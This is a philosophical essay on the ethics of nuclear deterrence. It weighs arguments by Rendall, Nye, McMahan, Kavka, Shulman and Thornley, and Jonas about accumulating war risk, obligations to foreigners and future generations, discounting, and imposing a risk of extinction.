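Rendall's argument depends on how small risks accumulate. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, which he thought a reasonable guess for the Cold War, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 0.99, and the chance of getting through *n* years is 0.99ⁿ. The chance of war is then 26 per cent over 30 years, passes 50 per cent in the 69th year, and reaches 63 per cent after a century and 87 per cent after two.

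Most generations would therefore enjoy the protection without experiencing the war. Rendall compared this arrangement with nuclear power, where one generation uses the electricity and others look after the waste. He thought the arrangement that risked war failed three tests of justice. People who did not know whether they would be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700 would not agree to it. It would deny later generations a world as good as the one we inherited. And the suffering after the war would outweigh the earlier benefits.

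Rendall conceded that the bargain might be defensible if only the generation alive during the war suffered. Each generation would have taken the same chance, and the benefits to the others might outweigh the loss to one. He called it exploitation because he expected everyone born after the war to suffer too, without having benefited from the earlier peace.

### Whether the risk must accumulate

Nye answers that nuclear history is like throwing loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds of the next, rather than like separate tosses of a coin. The Cuban missile crisis was extremely dangerous, but it frightened the leaders on both sides and so made war less likely the following year. He allows that a purely accidental war might fit the coin model, though he thinks such wars are rare and might stay limited.

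To answer Rendall, however, Nye needs the yearly risk of war to keep falling quickly enough, not just to depend on what happened in earlier years. The chance of a long peace is the chance of getting through the first year, multiplied by the chance of getting through the second if the first was peaceful, and so on. If the risk in each year stays at 1 per cent, the total chance of war passes half after 69 years, whether or not leaders have learned anything. Rendall reports a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin, which Nye used in 1986, showing that if the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a fifth every year, the chance of war over all future time is less than 5 per cent. If the risk falls more slowly, the total can be much higher.

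| Yearly fall in a risk that starts at 1 per cent | Chance of war over all future time |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 63 per cent |
| None | Approaches 100 per cent |

Rendall thought that a fall in the risk of a fifth every year was optimistic even for someone who believes in progress between states. New nuclear rivalries might raise the risk again, and more nuclear states would mean more chances of an accident. The historical record cannot settle the matter. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. The chance of avoiding war for that long would have been 93 per cent with a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, 46 per cent with 1 per cent, and only 2 per cent with 5 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a constant 5 per cent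 risk, but it is compatible with both of the smaller figures.

Nye is therefore right that nuclear war is not inevitable, and Rendall was too confident that it was nearly so. But Rendall's objection to what one generation does does not depend on war being inevitable. A generation that runs a risk of 1 per cent a year for thirty years exposes its successors to a 26 per cent chance of inheriting the results of a nuclear war. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is still 3 per cent. Future improvements would protect people from later risks but could not undo a war that had already happened.

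Whether this is exploitation depends on how long the damage would last and what later generations get in return. If deterrence prevents a conventional world war, people born afterwards also inherit the cities that such a war would have destroyed. If a nuclear war ruined the land for thousands of years, those cities would be poor compensation, and Rendall's charge would be fair. If it killed everyone, there would be no later generation to exploit, and the objection would have to be that extinction is bad in itself, as McMahan and Frick think. But if the climate recovered as quickly as it does in Xia and colleagues' simulations, and survivors rebuilt within a lifetime or two, most of the harm would fall on the generation alive during the war. Rendall admitted that the bargain might be defensible in that case.

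## Comparing the outcomes for the nation, the world and the future

A government that counts foreigners and later generations still has to compare a possible nuclear war with whatever its weapons protect it from. For Western governments in the Cold War, that was Soviet domination. In his 1986 essay, McMahan compared these two outcomes to argue that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons than to continue its policy of deterrence.

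### McMahan's premises

The argument has six premises, marked M to distinguish them from the four premises for counting everyone.

Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for Americans and their allies, for everyone else now alive, and where future generations are concerned.

M2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.

The present policy of deterrence will very probably prevent Soviet domination, but it has a significant chance of leading to nuclear war, even within about 30 years.

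M4. If the United States gave up nuclear weapons and relied on other forces, nuclear war would become less likely and Soviet domination more likely. The chance of domination would not rise by significantly more than the chance of nuclear war fell.

M5. Any other bad effects, even together with the higher chance of domination, would not outweigh the lower chance of war.

M6. One policy is better than another if it lowers the chance of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the chance of a much less bad one, as long as the rise is not significantly greater than the fall and no other bad effects cancel the advantage.

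Therefore American nuclear disarmament, combined with a non-nuclear defence, would be better than deterrence as the United States practised it in the 1980s.

McMahan did not conclude that disarmament was the best policy. He left open whether minimum deterrence, keeping only the smallest arsenal that can reliably deter a nuclear attack, might be better than both. He saw much to recommend it as a temporary policy, partly because the Soviet reaction would show what to expect if the United States went further.

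### War or domination

McMahan expected any two-sided nuclear war to escalate and probably kill most people in the United States and allied countries. Most people under Soviet domination seemed to find their lives worth living, and he thought most westerners would too under Soviet rule. An opponent could reply that liberty matters more than life. McMahan answered that an American who preferred death to Soviet rule would still be free to choose it, while a nuclear war would give no choice to people who preferred to live. The survivors of a war would not keep their freedom either. The historian Michael Howard had argued that any government able to rule the ruins would have to be authoritarian.

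The main objection is that Soviet domination might have been worse than McMahan assumed. He extrapolated from the Soviet bloc of the early 1980s, but a Soviet Union with no rivals might have ruled as brutally as it had under Stalin. If its rule had been permanent, it might even have counted as an existential catastrophe, like the worldwide dictatorship that Greaves describes.

McMahan thought the comparison was harder for people in neutral countries. Nuclear war might kill most of them. Even if it did not, he expected fallout, environmental damage and economic collapse to produce governments as repressive as those in the Soviet bloc. Many of these people also had less to lose from a Soviet victory than Americans did. He asked whether one would rather be a dissident in Poland or have been one in Iran under the Shah, whom the United States supported. But a neutral country might escape with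 much less damage if little soot reached the stratosphere. Its people could then reasonably prefer a war elsewhere to foreign rule at home, though not if the famine were as bad as Xia and colleagues estimate.

The main objection concerning future generations is that people who never exist lose nothing. But McMahan's comparison does not depend entirely on extinction, since he thought a large nuclear war would mean fewer future people, and worse lives for them, even if humanity survived. When he wrote the essay in the spring of 1983, most scientists seemed to consider extinction unlikely. He later added a note reporting that the theory of nuclear winter had made it look much more probable. Later climate models do not support that note, so the part of his case that relies on extinction is weaker than he thought when he published it.

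M2 combines these comparisons. Someone can accept that war is worse for every group and still doubt that it is "considerably" worse, especially if the most likely war is small. McMahan excluded small wars by defining nuclear war as the extensive use of nuclear weapons, with widespread destruction.

### How likely each outcome is

McMahan gave five reasons for thinking that deterrence was dangerous. Each side was building missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's, which gave both a reason to fire first. Each also feared falling behind in technology. Early research on missile defence had led to missiles with several warheads, which made a first strike easier to imagine. False alarms were common. Other states copied the nuclear powers, as when India developed its own capability partly in response to China's arsenal. Finally, a government that threatens to incinerate another country's people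 has to keep its own people afraid of them.

The 30 years passed without a nuclear war, but this is only weak evidence against M3, because war would probably have been avoided even at a risk of 1 per cent a year. But McMahan recognised that much depended on this premise. If the chance of war under deterrence is only 1 per cent, disarmament cannot lower it by more than one percentage point, while it could raise a small chance of Soviet domination by much more.

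M4 is the most disputed premise. McMahan thought a disarmed United States could not start a nuclear war and would have no missiles for the Soviet Union to destroy in a first strike. An accidental Soviet launch could not lead to a chain of retaliation either. The Soviet Union might also dismantle many of its own weapons, since a large share of them were aimed at American missile silos and bomber bases.

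His critics ask what would then deter a Soviet attack. The only plausible motive McMahan could think of was to force the United States to surrender. He argued that attempted blackmail would probably lead the Americans to rearm and scare other countries into building nuclear weapons. If the blackmail succeeded, the Soviet Union would have to control a large and hostile country. He conceded that a few American cities might still be destroyed, but he counted this among the harms of Soviet domination.

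Nye warns that unilateral steps could embolden aggressors if rivals do not reciprocate, and leave a country in effect "both red and dead". Japan offers some evidence for this fear, since it is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack and it could not retaliate. McMahan's definition does not resolve Nye's concern, because the inhabitants of the attacked cities would die whether the attack was called nuclear war or domination. If such attacks were likely, domination would be a worse outcome, and less different from nuclear war.

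The difference might still be very large. In *Immoral Risks*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey (1985) recalled his 1982 estimate that a two-sided war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If deaths are what matters, deterrence is better only if the two-sided war is less than a fifteenth as likely as the one-sided attack. If the chance of an attack after disarmament were 3 per cent, for instance, the chance of war under deterrence would have to be below 0.2 per cent. Lackey did not believe that war under deterrence was that much less likely. His method clarifies the disagreement with Nye, because someone who thinks that nuclear weapons make war between great powers extremely unlikely can accept Lackey's ratio of deaths and still reject his conclusion.

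The strongest challenge to M5 is that disarmament might lead to a large conventional war, for example in Western Europe. McMahan replied that a defence capable of defeating an aggressor can deter him, as can the threat of punishment. NATO's European members together had a substantially larger economy than the Warsaw Pact, so he thought they and the United States could afford such a defence. He did not consider what allies might do if they lost American nuclear protection. Nye thinks this protection helps to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. If he is right, American disarmament might have led several allies to build their own, although McMahan expected disarmament to set an example to other countries.

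### Which disaster to avoid

Even if McMahan had the facts right, one could reject his rule for trading one probability against another. In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle for someone who can say which of two disasters is worse, and which chances are larger, but cannot put reliable numbers on any of them. Kavka thought this person should choose the option with the best chance of avoiding both disasters, which he believed was deterrence.

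Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence carries a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war and a 2 per cent chance of Soviet domination, while disarmament carries a 1 per cent chance of war and a 12 per cent chance of domination. If the two disasters cannot both happen, the total chance of disaster is 12 per cent with deterrence and 13 per cent with disarmament, so Kavka would choose deterrence. McMahan would choose disarmament, because it lowers the chance of nuclear war, the worse disaster, by 9 percentage points and raises the chance of Soviet domination by only 10.

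McMahan pointed out that rankings alone might not show which policy Kavka's principle favours. If the chance of domination after disarmament were 10.5 per cent instead of 12, the ranking would not change, but the total for disarmament would be 11.5 per cent and Kavka's principle would favour disarmament.

Kavka's principle is reasonable when the two disasters are about equally bad, or when nobody can say how much worse one of them is. It is less reasonable when one could kill billions of people, because under it, reducing the chance of that disaster by one percentage point counts for no more than reducing the chance of the other by the same amount. Kavka accepted that if nuclear war were likely, limiting the scale of the disaster would matter more. McMahan also accepted that his rule has limits, since it might be rational to prefer deterrence if disarmament made Soviet domination almost certain.

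Neither rule gives much weight to how much worse one outcome is than the other. If war is a hundred times as bad as domination, a government should accept a much larger rise in the chance of domination than M6 allows. McMahan noticed this when he defended M2, but he left it out of the rule, perhaps because he did not need it. An expected-value calculation accounts for the difference by multiplying each loss by the change in its probability.

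### An invented example

Suppose a government is considering a more threatening nuclear posture. The posture would cut the chance of a defeat by 1 percentage point, and the country's citizens consider that defeat as bad as 10 million deaths among them. But it would also raise the chance of a nuclear war by 0.05 percentage points, and that war would kill 5 billion people, including 200 million of the country's citizens. These numbers are invented.

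The lower chance of defeat reduces expected deaths by 0.01 × 10 million, or 100,000. If the government counts only its citizens, the higher chance of war increases expected deaths by 0.0005 × 200 million, which is also 100,000, so it has no reason to prefer either policy. If it counts everyone now alive, the increase is 0.0005 × 5 billion, or 2.5 million.

Now suppose that 1 in 100 such wars would end humanity. The posture would then raise the chance of extinction by 0.0005 × 0.01, or 5 in a million. Future lives would outweigh present ones only if more than 500 billion people would otherwise live in the future, because a 5 in a million chance of losing 500 billion lives is an expected loss of 2.5 million.

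| Whose losses count | Gain from the lower chance of defeat | Loss from the higher chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Everyone now alive | 100,000 | 2.5 million |
| Everyone, with 500 billion future lives | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Everyone, with 10 million billion future lives | 100,000 | 50 billion |

The gain and loss in the first row are equal, so any concern for foreigners would count against the posture. A government with more to gain might reject it only if it cared more about foreigners. For example, if the posture cut the chance of defeat by 5 percentage points, the gain would be 500,000. The loss would be 100,000 citizens plus 2.4 million foreigners multiplied by *w*, the weight the government gives each foreigner relative to a citizen. The government should then reject the posture only if *w* is greater than one-sixth, so one that gave foreigners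 a tenth of the weight of citizens would adopt it.

The calculation also depends on how bad defeat is. Walzer would object that the loss of a community is not equivalent to any number of deaths. Still, with the original 1-point cut, someone who counts everyone now alive could approve of the posture only if they judged defeat worse than the deaths of 250 million citizens, which is more than the nuclear war would kill.

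### Deterrence may protect outsiders too

The example favours restraint partly because, in it, only citizens benefit from the posture. But deterrence, like the tank of poison on the border, may also protect outsiders, and a government with a wide moral scope must count that benefit too.

Suppose the invented posture also made a conventional world war less likely, and that this war would kill 80 million people. Cutting its chance by 3 percentage points would prevent 2.4 million expected deaths. The lower chance of defeat would prevent another 100,000, and the total would equal the 2.5 million expected deaths added by the higher chance of nuclear war. A cut of 4 points would make the posture better for people now alive, even though it made nuclear war more likely.

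Including future generations would make the posture harder to justify. Later generations might recover from a conventional war within a few decades, as Europe did after 1945, but extinction would leave no one to recover. However, a conventional war could turn into a nuclear one. If the posture prevented enough conventional wars, it might lower the overall chance of extinction, and the future lives in the table would then count in its favour.

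### Guesses about probability

There have been too few nuclear wars to measure how often they happen, so researchers have to estimate the probability. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley collect several estimates in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5 per cent, and Shulman and Thornley put it at about 3 per cent. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an 11 per cent chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez combined the judgments of experts and successful forecasters to estimate a 0.38 per cent chance per year of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Martin Hellman estimates the chance of a war between them that starts with a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent per year.

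If those yearly rates held for a century, Rodriguez's figure would imply a 32 per cent chance of war, and Hellman's between 2 and 39 per cent. The estimates cover different kinds of war, but they differ by far more than the definitions explain. Shulman and Thornley think it would be reckless to assume that the true chance this century is below 1 per cent.

A government choosing a posture needs to know how much the posture would change the chance of war, which is harder to estimate. In the invented example, someone who counts everyone now alive should reject the posture if it raises the chance of war by 0.002 points or more. The guess of 0.05 could therefore be 25 times too high without changing the answer. An error about direction matters more. If the posture made nuclear war less likely, as supporters of deterrence usually claim, both a national and an impartial calculation would favour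 it.

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka argues that ignorance does not excuse a government from considering consequences. He says that even when nobody can calculate reliable expected values, consequences should sometimes override other moral considerations if some possible outcomes are vastly worse than others. He limits this to choices in which a great deal of harm is at stake, people will probably suffer serious injustice unless the agent does the most useful thing, and the agent runs at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. This is a good reply to an official who ignores the risk of war because it is uncertain, but it does not show which policy has the better consequences.

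Nye is more cautious, and wants a reasonable prospect of success before anyone acts when a good result depends on a long chain of uncertain events. This counts equally against McMahan's hope that the Soviet Union would follow the United States in disarming and against a plan to fight a nuclear war and keep it limited. In both cases, a small, reversible first step would provide evidence at less risk.

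### Discounting the future

Governments usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At an annual discount rate of *r*, they divide the value of a cost or benefit *n* years away by (1 + *r*)ⁿ. According to Shulman and Thornley, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2 and 3 per cent, and the office that reviews federal regulations tells agencies to use 3 and 7 per cent.

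Discounting makes a moderate difference over ten years, but over centuries it reduces the weight of future deaths to almost nothing. At an annual rate of 7 per cent, a death a hundred years from now counts for about 1/868 of a death today. At 2 per cent, preventing one death today would be worth more than preventing eight billion deaths about 1,150 years from now.

Suppose 130 million people would be born every year forever if humanity survived. Without discounting, future births would pass the 500 billion in the invented example after about 3,800 years. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, all future births together would count as only 6.5 billion, so future lives would never outweigh present ones in the example.

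Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why agencies discount the future. The first is opportunity cost, because a government that spends a dollar on safety now cannot invest it and spend more later. This justifies discounting money, but it is a weak reason for discounting lives, and it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to spend the proceeds. The second is that people prefer to have good things sooner. People can act on that preference for themselves, for example by taking a holiday this year rather than next, but a government that discounts deaths in 2300 is choosing for other people. Delay also doesn't make a harm smaller, since Parfit's man-trap would be just as harmful if it caught the child after a hundred years instead of ten.

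A better reason for giving the distant future less weight is that it might never happen. Ord's estimates for two other dangers, artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics, imply a combined existential risk of about 13 per cent this century. If that risk continued at the same yearly rate and nothing else threatened humanity, people could expect about 740 more years before a catastrophe. At 130 million births a year, that is about 96 billion lives, well short of 500 billion. So anyone who expects trillions of future people must also expect these dangers to become much smaller. This adjustment reflects doubt about whether future people will exist and does not treat their lives as worth less.

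### Very small chances of very large losses

Without discounting, the opposite problem arises, because tiny chances of enormous outcomes can decide everything. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. If humanity's future would contain 10 million billion lives, as in Bostrom's estimate, then in the invented example a rise of one in a billion in the chance of war would cancel the benefit of cutting the chance of defeat by one percentage point, even though no official could detect such a rise.

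Shulman and Thornley raise a related objection to basing policy on the idea that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They say this argument "overshoots" because it would support more spending to guard against catastrophe, but also extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. For example, a government might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would not put up with this for long.

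One reply is to ignore any chance below some threshold. But a government that ignored chances below one in a million could take ten thousand steps that each raised the chance of extinction by one in two million, and together raised it by about one in 200. To avoid this, it would have to apply the threshold to its policy as a whole. Even then, the exact threshold would be hard to justify.

Another reply is that the value of the future does not grow in proportion to the number of people in it. This is compatible with both McMahan's view that quality and quantity are separate values and Frick's view that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. On either view, the comparison would not depend only on Bostrom's number, although neither includes an estimate of how much a smaller chance of extinction is worth.

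Keeping an arsenal and disarming each also carry a tiny chance of causing extinction, the first through an accident that nobody has imagined and the second through a secret race to rearm. Without evidence about which is more likely, these possibilities give a government no reason to prefer either policy. But estimates put the chance of a nuclear war at a few per cent a century, which is large enough to take seriously without multiplying it by trillions of future lives, so rejecting fanaticism does not justify ignoring nuclear risk.

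### What present citizens would gain

Shulman and Thornley think governments can avoid most of this dispute. In their chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), they argue that a government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time.) Their main calculation counts only American lives.

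They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for artificial intelligence, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war into a risk of at least 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. If such a catastrophe killed at least five in every nine people, and everyone faced the same risk, an American alive today would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one in the next decade, which they put at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

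They then consider a programme that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccines and monitoring for new pathogens, research on AI safety, and measures against nuclear war such as taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and strengthening international inspections. They estimate it would cut the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

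That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies value such a benefit in money by studying how much people pay to reduce small risks of death, or how much extra pay they demand to accept them. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. At a 7 per cent discount rate, the benefit falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of it, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

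The least certain figure is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine every way the decade might go, given the evidence, and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one case in a thousand. This is a guess, but some parts of the programme would be justified even if the true reduction were much smaller. They think the nuclear measures would probably cost no more than $10 billion. On their cautious assumptions, these measures would be worth the money if they cut the chance of a catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000. It is harder to establish that the measures would cut it at all, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about their effects.

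Their argument is useful because even a government with a very narrow moral scope can accept it. A government that acts only as an agent for its people, as Kennan described it, would be neglecting its job if it refused cheap protection against a catastrophe that might kill most of them.

### When scope still changes the decision

Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one devoted to the distant future. The best measures serve both purposes, and each further measure adds less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads widely, and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys humanity's future, making a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk. Halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point.

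Shulman and Thornley admit some differences. A shelter from which a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation would do little for most people now alive, so a government that counted only their safety would not build it. They suggest persuading citizens that the distant future matters, and then counting what citizens would pay for shelters as a benefit in the government's cost-benefit analysis. A 1989 case provides a precedent. An American appeals court struck down a way of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people get from knowing that wilderness exists, whether or not they expect to visit it. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters.

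Counting foreigners' welfare matters when a measure costs more than it is worth to one country. Shulman and Thornley imagine one that costs $1 trillion and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Under the same cautious assumptions, it would be worth only $646 billion to the United States, but a coalition of countries could share the cost. If no coalition formed, an American government that valued foreign lives at even a fortieth of American ones would have reason to pay the whole bill, because the measure would save more than 4.8 million foreigners in expectation. The Biden administration set a partial precedent when it included harm to people abroad in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide.

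Counting future generations can also lower the priority of preventing nuclear war. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war this century is fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one. A government that cared mostly about extinction and permanent collapse might therefore move money from nuclear risks to pandemics and artificial intelligence. Shulman and Thornley add that this shift would miss part of the danger, since even a war that humanity survived could leave it more vulnerable to other threats.

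Their programme mostly costs citizens money and makes them safer along with everyone else. The hypothetical posture, by contrast, protects citizens from defeat by putting billions of other people at greater risk. If it cut the chance of defeat by slightly more than 1 percentage point, it would pass a cost-benefit analysis that counted only citizens, but in one that counted everyone, the expected loss would be nearly twenty-five times the gain. A government cannot settle whether to adopt the posture by appealing to its citizens' interests unless it has already decided that the other people do not count.

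## Imposing a risk of extinction on people who have no say

Suppose a nuclear posture would prevent more deaths on average than it caused, even counting foreigners and later generations. A Peruvian could still object that a foreign government was gambling with her life without asking her. A good expected outcome does not answer her objection, which is about whether the government has the right to expose her to the danger.

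*Risk imposition* means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still imposed a risk on the people he passed, and most of them would say he had wronged them. But a sober driver also imposes a smaller risk on them. If everyone had a right to be free of any risk from others, nobody could drive to work, run a gas boiler in a block of flats or fly a plane over a town. Anyone who objects to nuclear weapons because they impose risk must therefore explain how that risk differs from the risks of ordinary activities like driving.

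### Conditions for a permissible risk

The usual proposals for justifying a risk are that the people exposed to it should consent, share in the benefits, receive compensation if they are hurt, and have a fair procedure for deciding how much risk to allow. Road traffic meets these conditions fairly well. Most pedestrians also ride in cars and eat food delivered by lorries, drivers carry insurance, and voters can replace a government whose speed limits they dislike. A nuclear posture meets them much less well for a teacher in Peru or someone who will be born in 2126, who have no say in it.

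The teacher has not consented. Peru's government joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five states as nuclear powers, and a defender might call this consent on her behalf. But those states promised in return to negotiate disarmament, so the consent was conditional at best, and Peru could not escape the risk by leaving the treaty. The person born in 2126 cannot consent now. Whether she would have agreed to the risk depends on what she would gain from it.

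The Peruvian teacher and the person born in 2126 might both benefit from deterrence. If it prevents a third world war, the teacher's country keeps its export markets and the later person inherits undamaged cities. But a conventional war between great powers would probably hurt Peruvians much less than it would hurt the people fighting it, while famine caused by a nuclear war could reach Lima. The teacher therefore gets less of the protection but much of the danger. The person born in 2126 benefits only if no nuclear war has ruined what she would inherit by then, which is the basis of Rendall's charge of exploitation.

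Compensation after a nuclear war is hard to imagine, because the states that owed it might no longer exist and many of the people owed it would be dead. Those states could compensate people in advance, for instance by storing grain for countries that rely on imported food. Whether they owe anything before a war happens depends partly on whether a risk is itself a harm. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* points out that tort law awards compensation only for a foreseeable loss or harm, so many more actions would call for compensation if exposure to risk counted as a harm. The teacher would then have a claim every year, even if no war ever happened.

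People outside a nuclear-armed state have some formal ways to challenge its plans. Nauru could put its case to the International Court of Justice, and the General Assembly could set up a scientific panel. But neither the Court nor the Assembly can make a nuclear-armed state change its plans, and someone who will be born in 2126 could at most have a representative speak for them there.

A risk can fail one condition and still be tolerable. A baby in a car seat has not consented to the journey, and a tourist crossing the road had no vote on the speed limit, but these risks do well on the other conditions. A nuclear posture does badly on consent, compensation and procedure, so justifying it to the teacher depends almost entirely on its benefits. Telling her that it saves lives overall would not be enough if most of those lives are American or Russian and her own is in more danger.

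### Prospects beforehand or harm afterwards

Contractualists ask whether an act could be justified to each person it affects, and they do not let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. This makes risk difficult for them, because they have to decide how strongly someone can object to a small chance of such a loss.

Imagine a disease that will deafen all of a country's million children in one ear. A vaccine would prevent this but kill one child, and nobody can tell which. *Ex ante* contractualists judge the vaccine by each child's prospects beforehand. They permit it because certain deafness in one ear for a one in a million chance of death is a reasonable trade for every child. *Ex post* contractualists judge the vaccine by the harm that results. One child will die, and no other child would have lost nearly as much without the vaccine, so that child's parents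 can object.

The ex post view seems too strict, since it would forbid driving wherever someone is bound to be killed for other people's convenience. The ex ante view may be too permissive. Suppose a government proposed to choose one citizen in a million by lot for a fatal medical experiment that would slightly improve everyone's health. Before the draw, each citizen might expect to gain on balance, so the ex ante view could permit the experiment. Some defenders of the view reply that the government must justify every stage of the plan, and that once it has drawn the lots, the chosen citizen faces certain death and can refuse.

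*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that both views overlook the distinction between epistemic and objective risk. If the vaccine kills only a child with an undetected allergy, that child was always going to die from it, and the "one in a million" risk is epistemic because it describes the doctors' ignorance. Objective risk is a real chance in the world, like the chance that a radioactive atom decays in the next hour. The article proposes "objective ex ante contractualism", in which only objective risk weakens a complaint, so the allergic child's complaint keeps its full strength.

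For the Peruvian teacher, the ex ante test is stricter than an expected-value calculation. The posture must be acceptable given her own prospects, so a government cannot offset her danger with its citizens' safety. But neither the ex ante nor the ex post version of contractualism explains why it matters that everyone would die together, so contractualists need some further reason. Suppose a posture gives each of eight billion people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a war that kills everyone. A pollutant that was certain to kill 800,000 people at random would give each person the same chance of death, so the ex ante view treats the two alike. An ex post contractualist who discounts for the chance that anyone will be harmed might even object less to the posture than to the pollutant, because the posture will probably harm nobody.

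They may do better with people who will live after a war. In *Risking Future Generations* (2018), Rahul Kumar uses Scanlon's contractualism to argue that a policy which risks seriously compromising later lives often wrongs the people who live them. In earlier work, summarised in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, he held that one person wrongs another by failing to treat him as someone she owes a justification. Because this definition does not mention harm, it would explain how a reckless driver wrongs the pedestrian he misses, and how a government could wrong Ana, the girl born after a nuclear war, although she would never have existed under another policy. Kumar's approach therefore gives her standing to object. The government wronged her if it gave no thought to whether it could justify the arsenal to people in her position, but not if it had a justification she could not reasonably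 reject.

### Jonas's rule

According to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people must never gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole," whatever the odds.

Hans Jonas thought technology had made a new rule necessary. According to *Technology and Responsibility*, earlier moral codes assumed that the human condition was fixed and that people's actions, and so their responsibilities, did not reach far. Modern technology has extended the reach of people's actions much faster than their ability to predict the effects. The hope of improving the world therefore cannot justify gambling with the whole of humanity, because people know too little about the odds.

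Existing principles did not supply the rule either. A maxim passes Kant's test if everyone could follow it without contradiction. Jonas (1980), in *Technology and Responsibility*, observed that the idea of humanity ending contains no contradiction, so a generation could pass the test while bringing that end about. He also held that people may risk their own lives, as Achilles did in choosing a short and glorious one, but not the life of humanity. In his view, a generation may not put the existence of later ones at risk in order to live better itself.

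In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas based the duty on a secular metaphysics. According to *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, he held that only the capacity to have purposes is valuable in itself, regardless of what anyone prefers. The paper finds this unconvincing, partly because responsible conduct would then be valuable only as a means of preserving something else. It argues instead that a moral principle undermines its own authority if it is indifferent to whether morality continues, so every sound principle must include a duty to keep moral beings in existence. But a rule can bind everyone who exists without requiring that anyone exist, just as a doctor's duties to her patients do not oblige her to ensure that there will always be sick people.

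Schell's claim that humanity has no right to gamble is also hard to apply, because keeping nuclear weapons and giving them up both carry some chance of extinction. A rule against any such chance would forbid a government from doing either.

One could read the rule as requiring the policy with the smallest chance of ending humanity. That would give guidance, but a government would have to accept conquest if this lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Even then, a supporter of deterrence in the 1980s could have used the word "essence" to claim the rule for his own side, by arguing that permanent Soviet control would destroy what is essential to human life.

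The rule is much more plausible for a gamble that people can decline. People don't have to run a particular experiment, and if it might destroy the world, they can wait until they understand it better.

### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb at the Trinity site in the New Mexico desert. Some of the scientists had earlier asked whether such a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to discuss this with the physicist Arthur Compton. The explosion would be hot enough to fuse light atomic nuclei, and Edward Teller had suggested that nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release enough energy to fuse their neighbours, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

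Such a fire dies out if the gas loses energy faster than fusion supplies it. Each fusion heats the surrounding gas, but hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculation. Teller then worked through the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, using assumptions more favorable to ignition than they believed were realistic. Their 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that the energy losses always exceed the gains, whatever the temperature.

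The report ended less confidently. Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Konopinski and his colleagues allowed for a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They said further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Bethe, however, later wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible.

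A different account appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was more than three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. Buck also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, that is Jonas's rule, which forbids even a three-in-a-million risk.

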